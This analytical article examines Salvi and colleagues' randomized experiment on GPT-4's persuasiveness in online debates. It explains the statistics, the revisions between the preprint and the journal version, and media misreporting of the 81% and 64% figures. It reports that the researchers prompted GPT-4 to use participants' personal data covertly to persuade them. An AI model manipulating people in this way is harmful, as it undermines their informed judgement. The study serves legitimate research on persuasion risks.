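# Francesco Salvi's GPT-4 persuasion study: from the 2024 arXiv preprint to Nature Human Behaviour

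## The experiment and the working paper of March 2024

Francesco Salvi's GPT-4 persuasion study is a randomized experiment on whether a language model can change people's minds in conversation. Americans held short written debates online about political and social questions, some against another person and some against GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Such a model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own. In some debates, one side also had a few personal facts about the other.

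Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported the first results, from 820 participants, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They labelled it a working paper and posted it on 21 March 2024 on arXiv, a public archive where researchers share work before journals have reviewed it. Their main finding was that people who debated GPT-4 when it had been given personal facts about them had 81.7% higher odds of ending in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version, with 900 participants, in May 2025.

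Three of the four authors, Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, did the work at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, where West heads the Data Science Lab. The fourth, Riccardo Gallotti, is at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. By his own account, Salvi took his master's degree in West's lab, was a visiting fellow at FBK, and is now a doctoral student at Princeton under Horta Ribeiro. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, West said the study was motivated by a common fear of arguing with a chatbot online without knowing it. He also wanted to know how much it helps the chatbot to have information about the person it is talking to.

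### What earlier experiments had left open

By early 2024, decent evidence showed that language models could write persuasive text, but nearly all of it came from single messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* in late 2022 and released a preprint in 2023. Their participants read one message supporting a policy, written by either a GPT-3-generation model or a layperson. Both types of message moved support by roughly two to four points on a 101-point scale. Goldstein and colleagues ran a similar test with foreign propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Agreement with the propagandists' claim was 24.4% among people who had read no article, 43.5% among those who read an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% among those who read the original. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) later tabulated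 experiments comparing models with people in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*. All the experiments in their table that used a GPT-3-era model relied on a single fixed message.

Research on microtargeting, which means fitting a persuasive message to the recipient's traits, had produced mixed results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political ads that ChatGPT had reworded to suit readers' personalities and found them slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found that its tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than its untailored ones.

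A conversation is a different test, because each side can answer what the other has just written. Companies also train chatbots for this use. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), from Gallotti's institute, FBK, presented the study as the first to measure persuasion in real conversations. This slightly overstates its novelty, since Salvi and colleagues themselves cite a chatbot from 2020 that tried to persuade people to give to charity and a debating system from 2021 that fell short against expert debaters. The literature lacked a direct comparison in which people and a modern language model argued under the same rules, with participants randomly assigned to debate one or the other.

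### One participant's debate

Take a participant who signs up in January 2024 through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. She has to be an adult living in the United States, she may take part only once, and she will earn £2.50 for what typically takes 16 minutes. The instructions forbid her to use AI tools. (The authors also read through the debates afterwards and threw out those with clear signs of AI use or plagiarism.)

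A participant first fills in a survey about her gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the platform randomly assigns everyone who has finished the survey an opponent, a topic and a side to defend, for or against. Suppose her topic is "Should the Penny Stay in Circulation?" She has one minute to rate her agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and report how much she has thought about it before. She does this before learning her side, so the side cannot influence her rating.

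The debate then follows a simplified version of the format used in academic debating competitions. She has four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut her opponent's opening, and three for a conclusion, in which she can answer the rebuttal or restate her case. Afterwards she rates her agreement with the proposition again, guesses whether her opponent was a person or an AI, and then learns the answer. People who had faced GPT-4 guessed right about three times in four, while those who had faced a human did no better than chance.

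Salvi and his colleagues started with 60 candidate topics, leaving out any that call for research, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. Twenty paid raters scored each topic. The researchers then dropped the ten on which opinion was most lopsided, followed by the twenty that raters thought hardest to debate, and sorted the remaining 30 into three groups by topic strength. Most people can argue about these topics without preparation; they include school uniforms, the death penalty and animal experiments. Excluding topics that call for research may have limited GPT-4's persuasiveness somewhat, since a model's biggest advantage over someone with four minutes to type is probably recall of facts.

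### The four conditions

The experiment varies whether a participant's opponent is a human or GPT-4, and whether that opponent has the participant's personal information. In the baseline, two humans debate and neither has personal information about the other. Plain GPT-4 also debates without this information, while personalized GPT-4 gets the participant's six survey answers. In the last condition, two humans debate and one can see the other's answers. The working paper covers 150 debates in each condition except the last, where the authors had 110 and were still collecting data.

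Salvi and his colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a release of GPT-4. They instructed it to pretend to be in an online debate, gave it the topic and its side, and limited it to one or two sentences per stage. They also told it to skip rhetorical greetings and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. For the rebuttal and the conclusion, the prompt included what the opponent had just written. The personalized version added the six facts, with the words "(important!)" next to political orientation. It also included instructions to use the facts "astutely" to make arguments more likely to persuade this opponent, without mentioning them or revealing that GPT-4 had them.

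This tailoring was very light, consisting of a short list and a two-sentence instruction. Salvi and colleagues argue that someone with richer data and a better prompt could get a stronger effect. The humans who received the same list had a harder task because they had to read it and work out how to use it within the usual time limit. The researchers concede that this may have hurt their performance.

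### How the authors measured persuasion

Salvi and colleagues preregistered the design. A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's design and planned analysis, made before data collection. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* explains that this is meant to keep the outcomes from influencing decisions about design and analysis.

The raw ratings need one adjustment before they can measure persuasion. If a participant defends the penny and her agreement with the proposition falls from 4 to 2, her opponent has persuaded her. Salvi and his colleagues therefore replaced each rating *A* from the "for" side with 6 − *A*, which turns her 4 and 2 into 2 and 4. They left ratings from the "against" side unchanged, so a higher score always means more agreement with the opponent. The method assumes that people who rate a proposition 4 would rate its opposite 2, which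 seems reasonable.

Salvi and his colleagues report their results in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a one-in-five chance gives odds of 0.25 and a one-in-three chance gives odds of 0.5. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In this example the ratio is 2, which means the odds are 100% higher, although the chance has not doubled. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at that level, and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

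To estimate the odds ratios they fitted a partial proportional odds model. Rearranged so that the odds of a high final rating stand on the left, it is:

$$\ln \frac{P(y > a)}{P(y \le a)} = \beta_T T + \beta_X X - \alpha_a - \gamma_a x$$

Here $x$ is the flipped rating before the debate and $y$ the flipped rating after it. The other symbols are:

- $a$, a cut on the scale at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of ending above that cut.
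- $\alpha_a$, a constant for each cut, which reflects how common low final ratings are there.
- $\gamma_a$, the weight of the starting rating. It can differ from cut to cut.
- $T$, three on-off indicators for the condition, all zero in the baseline. $\beta_T$ holds the effect of each condition, one number that applies at every cut.
- $X$, any further variables, such as demographics. The main analysis has none.

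A positive $\beta_T$ means that high final ratings are more likely than in the baseline. If $T$ goes from 0 to 1 and the starting rating stays the same, the odds of a final rating above any given threshold are multiplied by $e^{\beta_T}$. For personalized GPT-4, the coefficient is 0.60, and $e^{0.60}$ is about 1.82. The unrounded coefficient gives 1.817, an 81.7% increase in the odds.

So the number compares people's final levels of agreement, given their initial levels. The abstract's phrase "higher odds of increased agreement" is imprecise, because someone who drops from 4 to 3 agrees less with her opponent than before but still ends above 2.

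Salvi and colleagues analysed the ratings with a partial proportional odds model, which assumes only that each person has an underlying, continuous opinion that the scale divides into five ordered categories. A linear regression would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though nobody knows whether they are equal. Earlier work cited in the paper showed that this can produce systematic errors. The model is "partial" because a statistical test showed that the starting rating does not have the same effect at every boundary between categories, so the researchers let its effect vary. The test did not reject equal effects for the conditions, although the result for humans with personal data was close (p = 0.06).

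Both participants in a baseline debate count towards the results. In debates where one human could see the other's data, only the participant without access counts, so that the condition matches the debates with personalized GPT-4. That leaves 710 scored participants out of 820, by the paper's counts. Salvi and his colleagues widened their margins of error where needed, because two people in the same debate influence each other.

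### What the working paper found

Against the baseline, the three other conditions came out as follows.

| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized GPT-4 | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |
| Plain GPT-4 | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
| Human with personal data | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |

Only personalized GPT-4 differs significantly from a human opponent, and its interval is wide, from a modest advantage to odds more than two and a half times as high. The result holds when the model includes all six demographic facts; the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.57, which still means about 77% higher odds. For plain GPT-4, the data are consistent with a sizeable advantage over humans but also with a small disadvantage. For humans with personal data, they are consistent with a sizeable disadvantage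 but also with a small advantage, so neither row shows that the effect is zero.

Salvi and colleagues go further in the working paper's discussion section, writing that language models "significantly outperform human participants across every topic and demographic". But their result for plain GPT-4 was not significant (p = 0.31), which contradicts the general claim. They used the model with demographic variables to check whether some groups were easier to persuade overall (Republicans were, compared with Democrats) and whether an uneven mix of participants had distorted the results, but it does not estimate GPT-4's advantage within each group.

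Many of the human opponents were randomly assigned a side they did not believe in, which may have made them less persuasive, a handicap GPT-4 does not share. In the baseline debates, however, an opponent's prior view had no significant effect on how persuasive they were (p = 0.18). If anything, the estimate suggested that opponents were more persuasive when they argued against their own view. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 150 baseline debates, the analysis could have missed a moderate handicap.

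On the five-point scale, people in the baseline moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent, while those who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. In the other two conditions, the average change was also away from the opponent. Individual changes varied far more than these averages, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.2 points in both the baseline and personalized GPT-4 groups.

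Participants who moved away from their opponent's side moved towards the side they had been randomly assigned, which was not necessarily their own. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the procedure caused this, because each participant spent four minutes building a case before seeing the opponent's, and people who put arguments into words tend to persuade themselves. They cite earlier studies in which people's opinions hardened after they had expressed them or met with disagreement. The experiment cannot test this hypothesis, since no group wrote arguments without an opponent or read an opponent's arguments without writing their own.

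If this explanation is right, every opponent in the study had to undo some of the participants' self-persuasion before making any progress. Personalized GPT-4 and the baseline differ by 0.36 points. About three-fifths of that gap is hardening that appeared in the baseline but not, on average, against personalized GPT-4. The remaining 0.14 points are net movement towards GPT-4's side.

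## What changed between the two versions

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study on 19 May 2025, almost fourteen months after the working paper, under the title *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). The new abstract has nothing on plain GPT-4, but the publisher described that result in a press release, which is online as Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*

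| | Working paper | Journal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* | *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* |
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 19 May 2025 (August 2025 issue) |
| Participants | 820 | 900 |
| Design | Four conditions: human or GPT-4 opponent, with or without personal data | Twelve conditions: the same four, each with topics of low, medium and high strength |
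| Personalized GPT-4 against the baseline, odds of higher agreement | +81.7% (95% confidence interval +26.3% to +161.4%) | +81.2% (95% confidence interval +26.0% to +160.7%) |
| Plain GPT-4 | "still outperforms humans", though not significantly | "indistinguishable" from humans (press release) |

The headline figure barely moved, which could look like confirmation from a larger sample. It almost certainly isn't.

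### The 80 extra participants

When Salvi and colleagues posted the preprint, they were still 40 debates short in the condition where a human could see the other person's survey answers. Each of those debates had two participants, so the missing 40 account for the increase from 820 participants to 900.

This suggests that all of the growth was in one condition, which is not part of the headline comparison between personalized GPT-4 and the baseline. Both of those conditions already had their 150 debates in March 2024.

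The last debates were probably over within two months of the working paper, a year before the journal article came out. Salvi's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, shows a debate dataset with 750 entries, last updated on 15 May 2024. The working paper had 710 scored participants, and the finished experiment should have 750, with 300 from the baseline and 150 from each of the other conditions.

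The old and new confidence intervals have practically the same width on the logarithmic scale that the model uses. If the two groups in the headline comparison had grown in proportion to the whole sample, by about a tenth, the interval should have narrowed to roughly +28% to +156%.

So 81.2% is not a replication of 81.7%. A replication needs new participants, and as far as the numbers show, the same 450 people produced both figures. (The authors could have replaced a few debates along the way, which these totals would not reveal.)

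The estimate for personalized GPT-4 probably moved at all because Salvi and his colleagues fit one model to all the conditions together. All conditions share the constants and weights that link a participant's starting rating to her final one, so adding forty scored participants shifts the estimate slightly. The coefficient changed only from about 0.597 to 0.594, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) of about 0.19. A small change to the model could have had the same result. Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers.

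The new debates also provided evidence on whether personal data help humans persuade each other. In the preprint, the estimated effect was slightly negative and very uncertain. That finding seems not to have changed in the journal version, which includes all the debates. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, that human debaters did not benefit much from the data.

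### Narrower claims

Some of the new wording is better. The old title referred to large language models in general, while the new one names GPT-4, the only model the authors tested. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), Josep Curto, who teaches at the Open University of Catalonia, called for the same experiment with other models, such as Llama and Claude. The authors also replaced the old abstract's imprecise "increased agreement" with "higher post-debate agreement", which is what the statistical model estimates.

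The description of plain GPT-4 changed more. This comparison apparently gained no data either, so the estimate should still be close to the working paper's +21.3%. "Still outperforms humans" presents that estimate as if it were a finding. "Indistinguishable" is accurate if it means that this experiment found no clear difference between plain GPT-4 and humans. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the two are equally persuasive, which the working paper's interval, reaching +77%, does not support.

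The journal version's results by topic also no longer fit the working paper's claim about "every topic and demographic".

### From four conditions to twelve

The twelve conditions are the original four, each split into three by topic strength. The working paper had already sorted the 30 topics into three groups of ten. The plan called for five debates on each topic in each condition, so each of the twelve conditions should have 50 debates, for a total of 600. The original four conditions of 150 debates give the same total, so going from four to twelve required no new experiment.

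Sorting participants by topic group is legitimate because the platform randomly assigned both the topic and the opponent, human or GPT-4.

Topic strength is the average distance from neutral among the people who rated the topics beforehand:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |3 - A_{it}|$$

Here $A_{it}$ is rater $i$'s agreement with topic $t$ on the scale from 1 to 5, and $N$ is the number of raters. A rating of 3 adds nothing to the sum, a 2 or a 4 adds one, and a 1 or a 5 adds two, so strength ranges from 0 to 2. The direction of an opinion makes no difference, so a topic would get the maximum if half the raters answered 1 and the other half 5.

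According to Dolan, personalized GPT-4 was especially effective on topics where opinions were weaker, while its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on topics where opinions were stronger. The experiment is too small to show that GPT-4 loses its advantage when opinions are strong.

Even if topic strength made no difference, at least one of the three groups would probably show a non-significant result. With a third of the data, an estimate has a standard error about 1.7 times that of the full sample. If the true effect were +81% in all three groups, a typical interval for one group would run from just below zero to about +240%, narrowly missing significance. By a rough calculation, each group would have slightly less than an even chance of a significant result, and the chance that at least one would miss is about nine in ten.

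To show that the effect is smaller on high-strength topics, the authors would need to test the difference between the groups directly, and Dolan reports no such test. By the same rough arithmetic, that difference would be significant only if the odds ratio in one group were at least about 2.4 times the odds ratio in another.

### Abortion in the low group, school uniforms in the high group

I would be wary of the labels "low" and "high" even with far more data.

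 The raters' scores are on Hugging Face, and "Should Abortion Be Legal?" has a strength of 0.94. That puts it in the low group, just above the question about the penny at 0.88. The death penalty is in the low group as well. School uniforms, at 1.15, are in the high group. Of the 16 people who rated abortion, only one chose an end of the scale. (The working paper gives 20 raters per topic, but the file has between 16 and 20.)

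The boundaries between the groups are also very fine. Four topics score exactly 1.0, but three are in the low group and the fourth, on quotas for women in leadership, is in the medium group. If one rater had answered 3 instead of 4 on school uniforms, that topic would have swapped groups with standardized testing. The working paper's list of topics also differs slightly from the file's. The working paper has regulation of unhealthy food in the high group, where the file has international climate agreements.

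This matters more because Salvi and colleagues found that the groups "correlate very poorly" with how far each participant's own opinion was from neutral before the debate. The groups also had a negligible effect on whether participants changed their ratings in either direction.

Participants who started at 2 or 4 had 73% higher odds of changing their rating than those who started at a neutral 3, while those who started at 1 or 5 were no different from the neutral group. Ratings also moved less on topics that the raters knew more about, and abortion had the highest knowledge score of the 30 topics.

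Dolan links the high-strength result to earlier research in which people with strong views were harder to sway. That link is weak if the journal version kept the working paper's groups, because the result would then concern ten particular topics, and many of the people who debated them may not have had strong views.

### What participants thought they were debating

The working paper used participants' guesses about their opponent only to look for clues in the writing, and found two weak ones. People were more likely to guess "human" when the text was easy to read (p = 0.05) and when it used words such as "I" and "my" (p = 0.07).

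The journal version links participants' guesses about whether their opponent was an AI to changes in their opinions. Dolan reports that people who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, and suggests that an AI opponent may seem less threatening or less emotionally invested.

The correlation alone gives little reason to think that an "AI" label would make people easier or harder to persuade. Salvi and colleagues randomized the opponent but not participants' beliefs about the opponent, and participants gave their guess only after the debate. Believing that they faced an AI may have made participants easier to persuade, or those who found an argument unusually good might have decided that no stranger could have typed it in four minutes. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of the participants at the start what they are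 facing. The researchers suggested work along these lines in the working paper.

### Limitations

The working paper's three limitations are the randomly assigned sides, the time limits and a fixed structure that most online arguments lack. Dolan's summary of the journal version includes all three and adds that the participants were anonymous recruits from a research platform and may not resemble the wider population.

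The addition is fair because random assignment, which makes the conditions comparable with each other, does not make paid American survey-takers representative of everyone else. Two outside experts commenting for Science Media Centre Spain disagreed about how much this matters. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School thought the results would carry over to countries such as Spain. David Losada, a computer scientist, called the sample biased and wanted tests in other languages and places. He also questioned how easily anyone could get a person's ethnicity or political affiliation outside an experiment. Losada has the better case on the sample, since everyone in the study lived in the United States.

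Neither list includes the lack of a follow-up. Participants gave their second rating in the exit survey, and the design in the working paper has no later measurement, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

### Preregistration and peer review

Both abstracts call the study preregistered. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues link to the AsPredicted record and describe a design with four conditions. How to read the high-strength result depends on whether the record also includes topic strength as a factor. The comparison is a proper test, although a weak one, if they planned it in advance, but only a lead for further work if they added it after seeing the data.

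The authors formed the groups before the debates. Raters scored the topics in November 2023, and the authors began recruiting debaters in December. So the authors did not draw the groups to fit the results, but these dates don't show when they decided to treat the groups as a third factor.

The article also went through peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript for the journal. Nothing in the abstract, the press release or the news coverage connects the narrower title, the extra limitation or the more careful wording on plain GPT-4 to a referee, and the authors may have made these changes on their own. The larger sample, at least, was already under way in March 2024. Curto notes that the code and data are public, so other researchers can check the numbers.

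Salvi and colleagues have posted only the first version on arXiv. The entry links to the journal article, but its abstract still has 820 participants and 81.7%. EPFL's news story also has the older percentage. The arXiv paper also includes the sentence about "every topic and demographic".

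## What the 81% and 64% figures mean and how they were reported

The 81.7% in the working paper and the 81.2% in the journal version are increases in odds. The journal version also gives a figure of 64.4%, which is the same result expressed another way. The working paper's appendix lists the statistical model's coefficients, which can be used to convert the odds into probabilities, which are easier to picture. Apart from the published odds, their intervals and the 64.4%, the percentages in the next two subsections are calculated from those coefficients.

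### From odds to percentage points

Suppose we want the chance that a participant ends up on her opponent's side, with a final (flipped) rating of 4 or 5. For the cut between 3 and 4, Salvi and colleagues estimate a constant of 1.10. With the terms for the starting rating set to zero, the odds of ending above that cut in the baseline are

$$e^{-1.10} \approx 0.333,$$

which means a chance of 0.333 / 1.333, or 25%. Personalized GPT-4 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.60}$, about 1.82. The odds rise to 0.607 and the chance to 0.607 / 1.607, or about 38%.

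Out of 100 people who debate a human, about 25 end up on the opponent's side, compared with about 38 out of 100 who debate personalized GPT-4. The 82% increase in odds is therefore a rise of 13 percentage points, which makes that outcome 51% more likely.

The same odds ratio looks different at the other cuts:

| Final rating | Baseline | Personalized GPT-4 | Difference in points | Increase in the chance |
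| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or higher | 84.8% | 91.1% | 6.2 | 7% |
| 3 or higher | 60.8% | 73.9% | 13.1 | 21% |
| 4 or higher | 25.0% | 37.8% | 12.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 14.4% | 6.0 | 70% |

The odds are 82% higher in every row. For rare outcomes, odds and chances are nearly the same number, so the chance in the bottom row also rises by close to 82%. The two numbers differ widely for common outcomes.

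If the baseline chance is 25%, the working paper's confidence interval for personalized GPT-4 converts to a chance of about 30% to 47%, or a gain of about 5 to 22 points. For GPT-4 without personalization, the estimate is 29%, with an interval from 3 points below the human opponents to 12 points above them.

The researchers coded the starting rating so that setting its terms to zero represents an average over the five possible starting points, rather than a person with a particular opinion. Chances for a participant who starts at a neutral 3 can be calculated from the starting-rating coefficients, but they are rough because those coefficients have wide intervals. Against a human, she has about a 15% chance of ending on her opponent's side and a 31% chance of ending on the side she was told to defend. Against personalized GPT-4, these chances are about 25% and 20%. In both cases, she will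 most likely still be at 3 after the debate.

The raw ratings and the model give similar results. In the first worked example, the average final rating is 2.79 in the baseline and 3.17 with personalized GPT-4, a gap of 0.38 points. Salvi and colleagues measured average shifts that differed by 0.36 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a real difference for a ten-minute exchange in which GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences at a time, but it is much smaller than most people would imagine on reading "81%".

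### Where the 64.4% comes from

According to the abstract of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time "in debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive". The 64.4% figure almost certainly comes from the odds ratio, since 1.812 / 2.812 is 0.644.

To see why that division makes sense, simplify the outcome to two possibilities: a participant either ends on her opponent's side or doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance that she does after debating personalized GPT-4, and $q$ the chance after debating a human. Now draw one participant from each condition, both with the same starting rating. If both end on their opponent's side, or neither does, the pair is a tie. GPT-4 comes out ahead if only its participant does, which has a chance of $p(1-q)$. The human opponent comes out ahead with a chance of $q(1-p)$. Leaving out the ties,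 GPT-4's share is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)} = \frac{R}{R+1}, \qquad R = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

$R$ is the odds ratio. Dividing the numerator and denominator on the left side by $q(1-p)$ gives the right side. With $R$ = 1.812, the share is 64.4% for any $p$ and $q$. Applying the same formula to the journal version's confidence interval gives a range of 56% to 72%.

The formula is exact for an outcome with two possibilities, but the participants answered on a five-point scale. There, the full set of chances from the working paper's table leads to a slightly different split:

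- In about 47% of comparisons, the person who debated personalized GPT-4 ends with the higher rating.
- In about 29%, the person who debated a human does.
- In the remaining 23% or 24%, the two ratings are the same.

Without the ties, GPT-4's share is 62%. A finer scale would lower it further, to about 60% under the same model if people could report their opinions with perfect precision. The difference between 62% and 64.4% is too small to matter much. Counting the ties matters more, because it takes GPT-4's share below half.

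The 64.4% figure for "debate pairs" compares participants in separate debates, one against GPT-4 and the other against a person. It is based on which participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent. When GPT-4 debated, only the participant had an opinion that could change. GPT-4 did not debate the human opponent it was compared with, and nobody picked a winner, though the phrase "debate pairs" can suggest otherwise.

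### The coverage in 2024

EPFL's release on the working paper correctly described the 81.7% as an increase in odds. Robert West then referred to "the 82% number" without mentioning odds, and called the prospect of connecting a language model to people's Facebook likes "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the political consultancy notorious for using Facebook data to target voters. The experiment used six survey answers and no Facebook likes, so his comparison is a forecast of what richer data might do. West also said he was sure that people would try to use language models to swing the coming US election. He may well have been right that they would try, but an experiment about the penny and school uniforms is weak evidence on whether they would succeed.

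Reports outside the university soon stopped mentioning the odds. Croft (2024), in *ChatGPT's current iteration is almost twice as persuasive as the average human*, an article for an Australian legal trade magazine, wrote that GPT-4 with personal information was 81.7% more persuasive "than any human". "Almost twice" is a fair description of the odds, but Croft applied it to persuasiveness. He also quoted the working paper's sentence on the result, but stopped at "an 81.7 per cent increase", just before the explanation that the increase is in the odds. The phrase "any human" is unsupported because the baseline is an average over many people, some of whom may have been more persuasive than GPT-4.

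New Atlas' *GPT-4 is 82% more persuasive than humans* also leaves the personal data out of its headline but explains it further down. The article calls the 21% advantage of GPT-4 without personal data statistically insignificant. One commenter objected that anything above 5% is significant, confusing the size of an effect with the 0.05 threshold for a p-value.

A deeper problem with "82% more persuasive" is that no percentage makes sense there. Calculating how much more persuasive one opponent is than another, as a percentage, means dividing by the other's persuasiveness. But people in the baseline moved, on average, away from their opponents' positions, so by that measure human persuasiveness was negative.

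The Decoder's *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* reported that GPT-4 raised people's agreement with their opponents by 81.7%. In the worked example, the average final rating in the baseline was 2.79. An 81.7% increase would bring it to 5.07, which is above the scale's maximum of 5.

The OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, describes language models as significantly more persuasive than humans, "especially" when they have personal data. This overstates the result for GPT-4 without personal data. The working paper is partly to blame, because its own sentence about "every topic and demographic", which Croft also quoted, overstated the result too and could easily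 have misled a careless person or machine summarising it.

### Two percentages in one press release

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature Human Behaviour*, described the same number in two incompatible ways in its press release for the journal version. It opened by writing that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans "64% of the time", and two paragraphs later wrote that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Scimex, the science news portal that hosts the release, used "64% more persuasive" in its own summary.

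The opening is better than the later phrase, but it leaves out the ties, so a reader will assume that humans were more persuasive the other 36% of the time, when the figure on the five-point scale is closer to 29%. The later phrase is wrong because it presents a share of comparisons as an amount of persuasiveness. A reader who has seen both has no way to tell which to believe.

Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated "64.4% more persuasive" and, two paragraphs later, reported that GPT-4 boosted the odds of changing someone's mind by 81.2%. The second sentence is fine because, for someone who starts at 3, say, moving towards the opponent is the same as ending above 3, so the model's odds ratio applies directly. But a reader who takes both sentences at face value would conclude that GPT-4 was both 64.4% and 81.2% better. The article also begins by saying that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates"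 and is even more persuasive with personal data, but then reports that without the data its performance was indistinguishable from humans'.

Gizmodo also understated GPT-4's persuasiveness. It concluded from the weaker result on high-strength topics that GPT-4 would probably do no better than the reader at the Thanksgiving dinner table. But abortion and the death penalty, which are among the more likely subjects of a family argument, were in the low-strength group.

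Both figures describe personalized GPT-4, and one can be calculated from the other by simple division. Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, an article for the technology site eWeek, treated them as separate findings. According to the headline, AI wins 64% of online arguments, and the text adds that the study "further found" GPT-4 to be 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. This suggests that GPT-4 reached 64% without personal data and did better still with it. Ticong later limits the 64.4% to "debates with clear results", which is close to the abstract's condition, but few people who saw the headline will have read that far.

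Dolan's PsyPost article correctly restricts the 64.4% to cases in which the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, but the blurb PsyPost distributes with it makes the same slip, describing arguments as "over 64% more likely to sway opinions". The blurb is nearly right, by coincidence, for the neutral participant in the earlier example, who is about 62% more likely to end on GPT-4's side than on a human's. For other participants and other cutoffs, the increase can be much smaller or somewhat larger.

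Riccardo Gallotti described the finding accurately in FBK's announcement, saying that where there was a clear difference in persuasiveness, the AI was more convincing in 64.4% of cases. The data also support "81% higher odds of ending in closer agreement", as long as the word "odds" is included. For readers who don't think in odds, "about 38 people in 100 instead of 25" would be clearer than either, although it depends on the starting ratings and on where one sets the cutoff. Some headlines didn't use a number. *AI Can Be More Persuasive Than Humans in Debates, Scientists Find* (Davis, 2025), in the Guardian, fits the evidence well because "can be" leaves room for the condition that GPT-4 needed personal data.

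What the data do not support is "wins 64% of debates", "64% more persuasive", "81% more persuasive" or "81% more likely".

### "A landslide"

Salvi himself used some of the strongest language. On the day of publication, he posted on Bluesky that language models "can already reach superhuman persuasiveness", especially when given personal information. Two months later he told Dolan that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality". He said GPT-4 had been more persuasive about 64% of the time, and "that's not a tiny edge; it's a landslide", given how hard it usually is to change anyone's mind online.

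His point about difficulty is reasonable. Most people do not change their views on the death penalty after a ten-minute online exchange with a stranger, so even a modest shift can be impressive. But "landslide" is an election term, and this result was less lopsided than a 64 to 36 vote. The split on the five-point scale is closer to 47 to 29, with the rest tied, and the confidence interval for the 64% reaches down to 56%. The 0.36-point gap in average shifts is a clear but moderate advantage for personalized GPT-4.

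"Superhuman" was already in the air. West had used it in EPFL's release in 2024, and The Decoder ended its article on the working paper with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In chess, a superhuman program beats the world champion. The humans in this experiment were paid survey-takers with a few minutes to type. "Better than the average participant" is what the experiment can establish, and only for personalized GPT-4. (Later AI systems have out-persuaded expert debaters and professional canvassers in controlled experiments, so the word may be apt now. But this study could not have shown it.)

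In the same interview with Dolan, Salvi was much more careful about where the result applies. He compared the format to "a mini academic debate" and left open whether GPT-4 could compete in "the wild chaos of real online discourse". He warned of armies of bots targeting undecided voters, but said there was no evidence so far that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections, though such influence is hard to trace. These caveats are in tension with the phrase "already a reality", since the experiment showed the advantage only in timed debates.

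The outside experts who commented for Science Media Centre Spain differed more in emphasis than in substance. Carlos Carrasco-Farré was the most alarmed. He thought the study confirmed "with solid data" a growing concern about manipulation. He stressed that GPT-4 can adapt its message instantly for huge numbers of people, while a human needs time and effort for each one. He wanted platforms and regulators to monitor such uses and limit them where necessary. His argument about scale is a good one, and it doesn't depend on a large effect. A 13-point difference, or even a much smaller one, would matter to a campaign that could hold millions of conversations at little cost, if the effect held up outside the laboratory.

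David Losada described GPT-4's abilities as "equal or superior" to those of humans, which is more measured than most of the headlines. But "equal" is still too strong for plain GPT-4 because its interval is so wide. Losada also pointed out that the same abilities could be used for political manipulation or for good ends, such as encouraging safer driving or recycling.

Josep Curto argued that combining persuasion with flattery would worsen the risk of large-scale influence. Shortly before the article came out, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. The experiment did not test this combination, since GPT-4 was instructed to argue against participants, not to please them. Curto also called for a test in which the model itself gathers information about the user, which he considers the usual situation, instead of receiving a list from the researchers.

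## Whether personal data made the difference: the study's evidence and later experiments

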